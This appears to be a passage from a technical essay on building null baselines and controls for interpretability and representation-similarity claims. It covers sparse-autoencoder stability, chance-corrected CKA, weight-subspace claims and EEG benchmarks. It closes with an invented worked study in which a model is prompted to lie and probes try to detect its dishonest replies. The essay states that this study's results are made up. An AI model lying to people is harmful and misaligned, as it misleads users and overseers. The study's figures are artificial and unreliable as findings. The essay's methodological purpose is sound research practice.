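In a simpler version, every feature was equally common, so rarity can't explain the failure. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a whole batch instead of for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance.

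TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, since in Gemma-2-2B the frozen baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other autoencoder types.

### Do the same features come back?

Reproducibility separates trained from random models better than interpretability does. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of the others.

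In a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, and this held over a wide range of cosine cutoffs. The features could still get high interpretability scores. Many of them may detect single tokens, as in the random Pythia models. Such features could still fail to reappear across runs because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features, so each run may group the tokens differently.

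In the trained model, the unstable features of different SAEs spanned similar subspaces even though the individual directions differed, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Stability also depends on the type of SAE, so a stability score needs a random-model baseline with the same type. An older type had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether features that match across SAE seeds also have the same effect on the model's output. Li removed a feature from an image model, then separately removed its closest match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Across three settings, 12–70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second SAE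 had a frozen random decoder.

In a space with this many dimensions, it is almost certain that no random pairs will pass. Let c be the cosine between two directions and ρ the cosine between their activity patterns. At the layer where the removal takes place, the squared error relative to the first feature's contribution is at least 1 − c²ρ². A pair passes only if this error is at most 0.25, so cρ must be at least 0.87. In the model's 768 dimensions, the best match among 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.13. The control shows that pairs don't pass by accident, but it provides little evidence about how useful a random dictionary is.

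Li also trained SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, a stricter null. In the image model SigLIP, these SAEs left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on real activations and 14.0% for SAEs with random decoders. Covariance alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the reconstruction quality in SigLIP. The SigLIP SAEs weren't very sparse, however. Those trained on real activations used 223 features at a time, and those with random decoders used 929, more than the number of dimensions. Good reconstruction is much easier with that many active features than with a few dozen.

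## Do models converge once chance similarity is removed?

As language models become more capable, they agree more with vision models about which items are close neighbours, and correcting for chance similarity leaves this trend almost unchanged. The correction removes most of the reported convergence in overall geometry, because larger models can score higher on measures of that geometry even when their representations have nothing in common.

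In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that as neural networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. To test this, researchers run a vision model on pictures and a language model on the matching captions, then measure how similarly the two models arrange the items.

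### Two measures of similarity

Let X be one model's activation matrix, with a row for each of n items, and let Y be another model's matrix for the same items. The models can have different widths, d_x and d_y. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version of *centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one cloud of points is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. It is a global measure, because every pair of items contributes to it, however far apart they are.

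*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is a local measure. For each item, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each model and computes the fraction that the two lists share, then averages this fraction over all items. It uses only the neighbours' identities, not their distances.

The usual null for both measures shuffles the rows of Y, which pairs each picture with the wrong caption. The shuffle keeps the shape of both point clouds and removes only the correspondence between them.

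### Why wider models look more alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated representations can have a CKA well above zero. Suppose the columns of X and Y are all independent and have variance 1. Each entry of the cross-covariance matrix XᵀY/(n − 1) is then zero on average, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). The matrix has d_x·d_y entries, so

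expected ‖XᵀY/(n − 1)‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,024 items and two models of width 1,024, this sum is about 1,025, although every true covariance is zero. Dividing by the denominator of CKA gives, for two models of equal width d,

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, chance similarity is 0.20 at a width of 256, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.80 at 4,096. Models whose representations were pure noise would therefore appear to converge as they got wider.

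Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so their chance CKA is lower than their width suggests. The average CKA over all possible shufflings is exactly √(PR_x·PR_y)/(n − 1), where PR_x and PR_y are the participation ratios measured on the same n items. If both are 40, chance CKA is about 0.04 with 1,024 items, whatever the widths. Width matters only if wider models spread their activations over more directions, which they seem to do in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths on 1,024 images, the CKA needed to beat chance rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88.

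Chance also inflates real similarity. If two models have a true CKA of 0.25 and their activations vary equally in all directions, the measured value is about 0.63 when the width equals the number of items, and 0.85 when it is four times as large. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling recovers the true value in both cases: (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and (0.85 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25. Gröger and colleagues use this correction with a slightly stricter zero point, the 95th percentile τ of the shuffled scores:

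calibrated score = max(0, (observed − τ) / (1 − τ))

Neighbour overlap hardly needs correcting for chance. If two models are unrelated, each of an item's k nearest neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, chance overlap is about 1% at any model width.

### Choosing the best pair of layers

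Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare: two 12-layer models have 144, while a 24-layer model and an 80-layer model have 1,920. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above the average with 144 pairs and 3.4 with 1,920.

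Taking the maximum makes little difference for neighbour overlap. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the standard deviation is only about 0.001, so the best of 1,920 chance scores would be about 0.013 instead of 0.010. The effect on CKA can be larger because layers have different chance levels. Chance CKA is 0.02 for two layers with a measured participation ratio of 20, and 0.20 for two layers with a ratio of 200. Taking the maximum therefore favours layers with high chance levels, and a deeper model is more likely to contain one.

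To correct for this, the null has to repeat the selection:

1. Shuffle the items once, and apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model.
2. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this several hundred times, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, which reduces the number of independent comparisons. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with unrelated layers, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with the number of layers.

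### The trend that survives

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their texts. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
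| Procrustes (how well a rotation fits one cloud to the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, there is little evidence that the global geometry of vision and language models becomes more similar as the models improve, but this doesn't show that their global geometry is unrelated. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both global and local measures.

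The correlation of 0.45 is positive but imprecise, because it comes from only 12 language models. The correlation for the RV coefficient, another measure in the same study, fell from 0.92 to 0.31. The RV coefficient is mathematically identical to linear CKA on centred data, but the two results differ because Gröger and colleagues computed the RV coefficient for only four of the vision models.

The result for unbiased CKA is harder to explain, because this metric already subtracts the chance similarity due to width, yet its raw score had a correlation of 0.65 with capability. If calibration removed that trend, layer selection must have produced it. But chance scores vary little with 1,024 items, so it would be surprising if selection had such a large effect. Calibrating one fixed pair of layers per model would separate the correction for width from the correction for layer selection.

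### Neighbours, distances and spanning trees

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are. Part of their evidence comes from a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with exp(−distance²/2σ²), which falls quickly with distance when σ is small. At σ = 0.1, the raw score was close to 1, but the calibrated score was about zero. When σ is this small, each item is similar to almost nothing but itself, so any two models produce nearly the same similarity matrix. That matrix contains hardly any information about distances, so a calibrated score near zero is weak evidence that the models disagree about them.

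*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA is global and uses numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores them. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a global measure that does not compare numerical similarities. It builds each model's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items with the least total length. The measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. The share expected by chance is 2/n, or about 0.2% for 1,024 items.

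On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size, even after calibration. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure.

That conclusion is stronger than the measure allows. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and at most two items can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. This could easily explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968. Counting only the links between items that aren't close neighbours would be a better test of global agreement.

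You and colleagues also tested distances directly, by giving each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, 39% of the calibrated neighbour overlap and 35% of the tree overlap remained. At a setting ten times as strict, less than 6% of either remained. The trend with model size also weakened, which is more relevant than the loss of overlap because some loss is inevitable when no link can gain weight.

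The shuffled baseline doesn't isolate agreement on distances. Shuffling the items leaves very few shared neighbours, so a real pair of models can score above this baseline just by sharing more of them. A more specific null would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances in one of the models.

### Measures that stay above zero

Shuffling the pairing doesn't bring every similarity measure to zero. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) calculated eight measures on three image classifiers, using activations just before the output for all but the last measure. One control was to shuffle the images, and another was to compare each trained network with an untrained copy.

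| Measure | Value if identical | Shuffled images | Trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased CKA | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.010 to 0.058 |
| Correlation of distances (RSA) | 1 | −0.006 to −0.003 | 0.015 to 0.181 |
| Distance correlation | 1 | 0.000 to 0.024 | 0.127 to 0.296 |
| Bures similarity | 1 | 0.264 to 0.294 | 0.129 to 0.383 |
| Angular CKA | 0 | 1.570 to 1.571 | 1.512 to 1.561 |
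| Procrustes distance | 0 | 484 to 1,109 | 542 to 1,343 |
| Soft-matching distance | 0 | 17 to 54 | 16 to 30 |
| Divergence between outputs | 0 | 0.197 to 0.630 | – |

The first three measures return to about zero. The last four are distances, where zero means identical, so unrelated data should give high values. For example, angular CKA is the angle whose cosine is CKA, so a value of 1.571 radians, a right angle, corresponds to a CKA of zero.

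Only Bures similarity has a misleadingly high chance level. It sums the singular values of XᵀY, which can't be negative, so chance alignments add up instead of cancelling. Scores between different trained architectures ranged from 0.478 to 0.595, only about twice the shuffled value, and Armenta doesn't treat them as evidence of shared structure.

Debiased CKA can also fall below 1 for two networks that compute the same function. Armenta randomly rescaled the neurons of each network and adjusted the weights to keep its outputs the same. Debiased CKA between the original and rescaled networks was 0.90 to 0.94.

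### Similarity that comes from the inputs

A shuffled pairing can't show that training created the similarity between two networks, just as shuffled labels can't show that training created what a probe finds. Two networks that process the same images can agree because similar images remain similar in both. In Armenta's results, distances in a trained DenseNet had a correlation of 0.181 with those in an untrained copy, compared with about zero when the images were shuffled.

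Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks and found no such effect, with calibrated CKA staying at zero. That result probably depends on the inputs. If two random linear layers of width d receive inputs that vary equally in p directions, their CKA is about d/(p + d), however many items there are. With 1,000 units and 100 input directions, that is 0.91. Most of the variation in real images lies in relatively few directions, so we can't safely assume that unrelated networks would score zero on them.

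The inputs account for at most about 16% of the similarity between trained classifiers, as measured by debiased CKA. Pairs of different trained architectures scored 0.36 to 0.54, while the highest score against an untrained copy was 0.058. Comparing two different untrained architectures would give a more closely matched baseline.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues used a wider range of baselines in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects and split each model's similarity matrix into 50 dimensions, each assigning a non-negative number to every photograph. They then matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models. A dimension's *universality* is its average squared cosine with its matches in the other models.

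This score needs a shuffled baseline because even unrelated lists of non-negative numbers usually have a positive cosine. After calibration against shuffled photographs, the scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Retraining can't explain the gap to 1, because the researchers got slightly different dimensions each time they repeated the split on the same models. This variation limits the typical score to about 0.84.

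Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the floor. Noise checks the procedure, pixels test whether simple resemblance between photographs is enough to produce a high score, and untrained networks also include the effect of architecture. Their low scores are good reason to think that training produced the shared dimensions. When people looked at the highest-scoring photographs for each dimension, they found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal.

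Comparisons between pictures and captions need another control, because the two models may agree only on broad topics. Suppose 1,000 items fall into 20 equal topics, and each model picks ten neighbours at random from an item's own topic. Their expected overlap is 10/49, or about 20%, compared with about 1% if they picked from all the items. Shuffling captions only within topics would leave the overlap at 20%, showing that topics explain it. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffling for grouped data, but their main results use unrestricted shuffling. Local agreement between vision and language models is therefore real, but some of it may reflect little more than shared topics.

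### One subspace for hundreds of models

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that the weights of networks with the same architecture use nearly the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of task and initial weights. To find these directions, they stacked the weights of many models, subtracted a mean, and computed the strongest directions of what remained. In 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, 16 or fewer directions per layer held most of the information.

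They also tested whether the directions were sufficient by using 16 shared directions to rebuild five vision transformers that hadn't contributed to the subspace. Average accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 87.8%. Their theorem concerns how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace and, as they note, doesn't imply that a low-rank one exists.

Kaushik and colleagues report two baselines. One is a reference curve for independent subspaces, which they describe as the naive expectation that models would learn distinct directions. The other rebuilds the Mistral adapters from the leftover directions, which works far worse than using the strongest ones. This shows that the strongest directions matter more, but that would also be true of a single model compressed on its own.

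The rebuilt models' accuracy needs a simpler baseline, because the method adds the mean back. If the models all started from one pretrained checkpoint, their mean is close to that checkpoint and may work well by itself. The subspace also leaves out the first and last layers, which differ between tasks. Comparing the rebuilt models with the mean alone would show how much accuracy the 16 shared directions add.

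The two versions of the method subtract different means. The version that compresses both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix subtracts the average matrix, which removes any starting point the models share. The version that compresses only the rows or only the columns subtracts a single average row or column, so the pretrained weights stay in the data. The spectrum of 500 lightly fine-tuned models would then closely resemble that of the pretrained model they all started from, even if fine-tuning had changed each in an unrelated way.

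The number of models also matters. Suppose each model's weight update uses three equally strong directions, unrelated to those of any other model. Five models use 15 directions in total, so a 16-dimensional subspace captures all of their updates even though the models have no directions in common. With 500 models, the total is 1,500 directions, and the best 16 capture about 1%. Kaushik and colleagues studied collections of both sizes, including one of five ResNet-50 image classifiers.

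A suitable null would subtract the common starting weights, rotate each model's update at random, and then apply the same centering to the same number of models. This keeps each update's singular values and destroys only the alignment between updates. Rotating the full weights would also destroy the common starting point, so 500 nearly identical copies of one checkpoint would pass the test.

Beating this null would show that the updates share directions, but not that the tasks cause the overlap. Adapters for the same model also receive similar activations, which shape their updates. Training the same number of adapters on shuffled text would show how many of the shared directions appear without the original tasks.

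For nine ResNet-50 classifiers trained independently from scratch, with no common checkpoint, Kaushik and colleagues report an average accuracy of 77.9% with the shared subspace on tasks outside the set used to build it, compared with 81.0% for the original models. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the order of hidden neurons in such networks is arbitrary. Reordered initial weights are just as likely, and they lead to the same trained network with its neurons reordered. Averaged over many independent runs, the weights must therefore vary equally in every direction among the hidden neurons, except the direction that weights them all equally.

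A shared subspace can still exist where positions have a fixed meaning, such as the nine cells of a 3 × 3 filter. The result could also come from having only nine models, or from keeping many directions, since the method can keep as many as it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance. A direct check would shuffle the order of the hidden neurons separately in each network and adjust the next layer to match, which doesn't change what the network computes. If the networks are independent and nobody has matched their neurons beforehand, the subspace should capture as much after the shuffle as before. If it captured less, the networks would have had something else in common, such as the same random seed.

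## How should the null for a new claim be built?

The null for a new claim should keep everything that a rival explanation relies on and remove only what the claim adds. Most claims have several rival explanations, so they need several nulls.

### From a claim to a set of nulls

1. Write the claim as a contrast: the statistic is higher for A than for B, where B is something specific.
2. List the other explanations that would produce the same result.
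3. For each one, choose a null that keeps what that explanation relies on and removes what the claim adds.
4. Before looking at the results, fix the statistic and the rule for every choice that depends on the data, such as the layer or the number of directions.
5. Run the whole pipeline on each null, including those choices.
6. Report the real value, the average null value and the spread of the null values, along with any p-value.

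The contrast matters because people can agree on a result and still disagree about what it was compared with. *Null importance* (2026) traces much of a dispute in genomics to this. Some models predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers suppress one gene. Such a model can look effective by learning the response that all such experiments share, without learning anything about particular genes. If the claim is about particular genes, the null should predict the same response whichever gene is suppressed.

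One claim can need very different nulls. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, used language models' activations to predict the brain activity of people learning video games. Shuffling the activations in time made the predictions much worse, so the match wasn't just due to the broad structure of the session. But an untrained network might pass that test too, because its activations also follow the events of the game, so Botos and colleagues also tested untrained copies. The trained models' predictions correlated with brain activity 6.4 to 6.9 times as strongly as the untrained copies' did, so the floor share is about 15%.

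Step 6 requires the values themselves because a trivial difference can equal many standard deviations when the null hardly varies, as with random walks in millions of dimensions.

### What to match

A null should match the real run in whatever the rival explanation holds responsible. If the rival is that longer training concentrates the weights, the null needs the same number of steps. If it is that the weights moved further, the null needs an update of the same size. These quantities depend on each other, so matching one can unmatch another. Altaf's runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B show this:

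| Training data | Steps | Tokens, relative to instructions | Size of update | Training loss | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,840 | 1 | 10.4 | 1.00 | 0.097 |
| Code, tokens matched | 680 | 1 | 6.3 | 1.11 | 0.094 |
| Code, steps matched | 1,820 | about 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.13 | 0.114 |
| Shuffled words | 1,920 | 1 | 12.3 | 5.40 | 0.042 |

Matching the steps also brought the code update to nearly the right size, but it used far more text. The choice makes little difference here, because the floor share is 101% with tokens matched and 95% with steps matched. If two versions of a control lead to different conclusions, a paper should report both.

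Training loss is the hardest to match. Altaf's preference run with half the labels swapped had the same number of steps and update size as the real run, but its loss was 0.83 instead of 0.69. To match the loss, Altaf would have had to train the model until it memorised the swapped pairs, which would have changed the number of steps and the update size. Loss also partly reflects what the model learns from the labels, so matching it can remove some of the effect under study.

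A control can be uninterpretable if it differs from the main run in more than the property being tested. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, adapted a model of electrical brain recordings (EEG) separately with correct and scrambled labels. The scores were almost identical, at 0.8397 and 0.8392. But the correct-label runs could train for up to 20 passes through the data and the scrambled-label runs for only 10, so Zare draws no conclusion about the effect of the labels.

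The null needs the same numerical precision as the data it is compared with when changes are small. When Altaf shrank an update very slightly and stored the result in bf16, rounding erased 88% of the change. In steering experiments, a researcher has to choose whether the null vectors match the real ones in length or in how much they disturb the model.

### Too weak, too strong or broken

A null is too weak if it lacks structure that the rival explanation would produce. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, at least 15 of the 141 hypotheses showed large effects that vanished under stricter nulls. One of them raised AUROC by 0.112 on average and had a positive effect in all six groups of test data, but it survived the stricter nulls in only one group.

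A null is too strong if it keeps part of the signal. Altaf's swapped-label run still trained on half of the pairs with their original labels. Shuffling the labels of a small data set can also keep part of the signal. With ten examples in each of two classes, about 9% of random shuffles leave at least 70% of the labels correct. The permutation p-value is still valid, but the test is more likely to miss a real effect. Nulls that keep the signal are especially risky if a claim must beat every null, because just one of them can make a true claim fail. A researcher can check for this problem by computing the null on artificial data in which the claim is true.

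A null is broken if the randomized model behaves unlike any working model. Altaf ruined Qwen3-0.6B with random updates, which were suitable for testing rank measures. But if a steering vector had no effect on the ruined model, we would learn little about the vector, because perhaps nothing could steer such a model towards sensible answers.

The test for whether a model is broken also has to suit the type of model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, but it can make a broken model look better than a working assistant because assistants predict plain web text poorly. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with the random update, which broke the model, and to 50.1 with the real post-training update, which produced a working assistant.

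### Splitting random initialization into parts

Random weights differ from trained ones in many ways, so a comparison between them doesn't show which difference matters. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, changed one property at a time. They measured the R² with which a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in 13 trained image classifiers.

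Spiridonov and colleagues randomized one layer at a time and kept its real inputs. Many of these layers include batch normalization, which rescales each channel using a stored mean and variance. The stored values suit the trained weights, so they estimated new ones for the random weights.

A weight matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. This makes it possible to keep one part and randomize the other. These are the average effects in ResNet-50, relative to a fully random layer:

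| Layer | What it keeps from training | Change in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-matched | Singular values | −0.021 |
| Direction-matched | Singular directions | +0.035 |
| Sparsity-matched | How often each channel is active | −0.022 |
| Normalization-matched | Learned scale and shift of batch normalization | −0.019 |
| Trained | Everything | −0.003 |

The plain comparison in the last row suggests that training hardly changed how much of the input can be reconstructed, but the partial controls suggest that it had opposing effects that nearly cancelled. These controls don't divide the total into exact parts because the properties overlap and interact. Spiridonov and colleagues treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

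To check whether the type of random draw matters, they added an orthogonal control, which uses random weights whose singular values are all equal. In the nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, this control typically changed R² by only 0.004 to 0.014.

A control counted as explaining a network if it removed at least half of the squared gap between the trained and random layers, a threshold chosen before the results were seen. Matching sparsity in AlexNet and matching normalization in DenseNet121 each removed 87%, but no control explained ResNet-50. Up to eight controls were tried per network, so an occasional success could be luck.

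Which of these controls suits a spectral claim depends on what the claim is about. A spectrum-matched null reproduces every rank measure by design, so it can't test a claim about rank. It is a good test of whether particular directions matter, and Altaf used it this way by keeping an update's singular values and randomizing their directions.

Randomizing a single layer keeps what the earlier layers learned. In VGG16, R² was on average 0.124 lower after training on CIFAR-100 than after training on CIFAR-10. With random weights in the measured layer, the difference was still 0.123, so it came almost entirely from the inputs to that layer.

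### Controls in sequence

Zare tested whether five pretrained EEG models classify recordings better than simpler methods do. The protocol has four conditions, and a claim stops at the first one it fails:

1. The model beats the stronger of two sets of handcrafted features.
2. The confidence interval for its margin excludes zero.
3. Its pretraining data didn't include the test data or anything closely related.
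4. It beats the same architecture with random weights, and its probe beats shuffled labels.

The best case was seizure detection in 23 patients. The REVE model reached an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.691 for random weights and 0.502 for shuffled labels. Zare repeated the whole probing procedure for each of the 100 shuffles, and none reached the real score (p = 1/101). But a stronger classifier using handcrafted features reached 0.739. REVE's margin over it was 5.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. Because that interval includes zero, the claim did not meet the second condition.

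On recordings from a Korean dementia clinic, all five models scored below the handcrafted features and did not get past the first condition. In a separate comparison there, REVE scored lower than the same architecture with random weights (0.570 against 0.667).

A claim must pass every control, so one that fails early doesn't need to be tested further. Beating shuffled labels can't make up for failing to beat a simpler method. So it makes sense to start with the controls that need the least compute, and to retrain a model only for claims that pass them. The later controls can still help answer other questions, such as whether REVE's pretrained weights help with seizures.

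A claim that must pass every test needs no correction for the number of tests. If one rival explanation is true, the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing that rival's test, so its chance of passing all of them can't be higher. However, true claims also fail more often when they must pass every test. With five independent tests that each detect a real effect 80% of the time, only 33% of true claims pass all five.

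A failure may therefore mean only that there is too little evidence. REVE's margin over the handcrafted features might be real, and data from more patients could settle whether it is. Zare also wrote the four conditions after doing the analyses. A new study should set them beforehand.

### Draws, training runs and cost

Twenty permutations give a minimum p-value of 1/21 (0.048), which is just low enough for one test at the 5% level. A researcher who tests 20 layers separately and divides the 5% among them needs at least 399 permutations. More permutations also make the estimated p-value less variable. If the true p-value is 0.05, an estimate from 100 permutations has a standard deviation of about 0.02.

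Shuffling one trained model, however many times, doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs. If the claim is about a training method, the researcher needs several real runs and several null runs, with different random seeds. Splitting the runs evenly between real and null requires fewer runs than comparing one real run with many null runs. If three real runs all score above three null runs, p is 1/20, because only one of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three gives that result. Reaching the same p with a single real run would take 19 null runs.

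For small models this is affordable. On a single 6 GB graphics card, Altaf's preference runs took 3.6 to 8.6 hours each, and the other fine-tuning runs took 1.3 to 3.7 hours. For large models, researchers usually need a cheaper substitute:

| Substitute | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Retrain a smaller model of the same family | Evidence that the floor is the same at full size |
| Fine-tune a released model on null data | Any test of what pretraining created |
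| Use an early checkpoint of the same model | A clean null, since the checkpoint has already learned something |
| Randomize one block of layers | Any test of what the other layers learned |
| Randomize all the weights | The effects of training itself, which a training-dynamics floor would include |
| Shuffle a probe's labels | Any test of whether training created the information |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several nulls for a finished model require at most one pass of the data through the network. However, only the first two substitutes involve new training, so only they can estimate a training-dynamics floor.

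### Positive controls

A test that rejects the claim for every null may also reject every true claim. A *positive control* checks for this with a case where the claim is known to be true, so the test should accept it. SteerCheck used its direction for switching from English to French as a positive control.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses both kinds of control on simplified descriptions of physical systems. A common requirement is that the simplified description can predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly, and it passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. The paper therefore adds a second requirement, that the description preserve chosen measurements of the system. In artificial systems with known answers, the two requirements together rejected all 72 nulls and accepted all 24 correct descriptions. When an algorithm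 had to estimate the correct descriptions from data, only 17 of 24 passed, a weakness that the nulls alone would not have revealed.

Rejecting nulls also doesn't establish what an accepted result means. The paper tested sparse autoencoder features by checking whether each was active mainly before a particular token. This test rejected all 16 null features. But removing a strongly associated feature from the model specifically harmed the prediction of its token in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for control features with similar activity. The association is therefore informative but not enough to show what a feature does.

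### An invented study of an "honesty subspace"

Suppose a team claims that a language model represents honesty in a four-dimensional subspace of its activations. All the results below are made up.

The team writes 300 pairs of prompts on 30 topics. One prompt in each pair leads the model to answer honestly and the other leads it to lie. The team records the model's 4,096-dimensional activations at the end of each reply, then uses 20 topics for fitting and keeps the other 10 for testing.

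For each fitting pair, the team subtracts the honest activations from the dishonest ones. It then finds the four strongest singular directions of the 200 differences, without subtracting their mean, and trains a linear classifier on the activations' coordinates along those directions. It picks the best of 32 layers by cross-validation on the fitting topics. The four directions account for 62% of the differences' energy, and the classifier's AUROC on the test topics is 0.93.

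The claim has two parts that can fail separately. One is that the honesty differences are unusually low-rank, and the other is that the subspace detects dishonesty. The team fixes the number of directions at four, writes down the rival explanations and orders the controls by cost:

| Rival explanation | Null | Null result | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contrast between prompts gives low-rank differences | 20 contrasts unrelated to honesty, such as formal and casual writing | Energy share: average 57%, range 45–68% | 62% |
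| The procedure can separate any labels | Honest and dishonest labels swapped in randomly chosen whole topics, 999 draws | AUROC: 95th percentile 0.74 | 0.93 |
| The architecture passes on the wording of the prompts | 20 copies with random weights but trained word embeddings | AUROC: average 0.71, highest 0.75 | 0.93 |
| The subspace detects false replies of any kind | A subspace fitted to correct replies and sincere mistakes | AUROC: 0.88 | 0.93 |

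Every null uses the same number of pairs and topics, similar reply lengths and the same choice among 32 layers.

The team first considered testing the energy share with swapped labels too. That null would have been too strong. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference, which doesn't change the singular values, so every draw would have given exactly 62%. Gaussian noise would have been too weak, since its four strongest directions hold only about 3% of the energy.

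The low-rank part of the claim fails against the unrelated contrasts. Six of the 20 have an energy share of at least 62%, so p is 7/21, or 0.33. The floor share is (57 − 3) / (62 − 3), or about 92%. The team drops "low-rank" from the claim and continues with detection.

The classifier scores 0.93, easily beating the swapped labels (p = 0.001). It also beats all 20 random copies (p = 1/21). However, the random copies score 0.71, so their floor share, measured from chance (0.5), is (0.71 − 0.5) / (0.93 − 0.5), or 49%. About half of the classifier's score above chance therefore needs no training beyond the word embeddings.

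The comparison with sincere mistakes is the hardest. The difference in AUROC is 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.11 across the test topics. Because the interval includes zero, the team can't rule out that its subspace detects false statements in general.

To interpret this failure, the team runs a positive control, altering the activations so that lies and sincere mistakes differ by a known amount. The procedure detects a true difference of 0.10 in 18 of 20 trials, but a difference of 0.05 in only 7 of 20. It would therefore probably have detected a large honesty-specific signal, but it could easily have missed a small one.

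The team had also planned a steering experiment, with random directions matched for how much they disturb the model's other predictions. The team doesn't run it to support the honesty claim, because a steering experiment can't show that the subspace concerns lies rather than false statements unless it compares the two.

The team can report that four directions fitted to honest and dishonest replies detect dishonest replies on new topics in this model, but it can't yet call them an honesty subspace. It would need about 40 test topics instead of 10 to halve the width of the interval. It would also need to run the same tests on other models to make a claim about language models in general.
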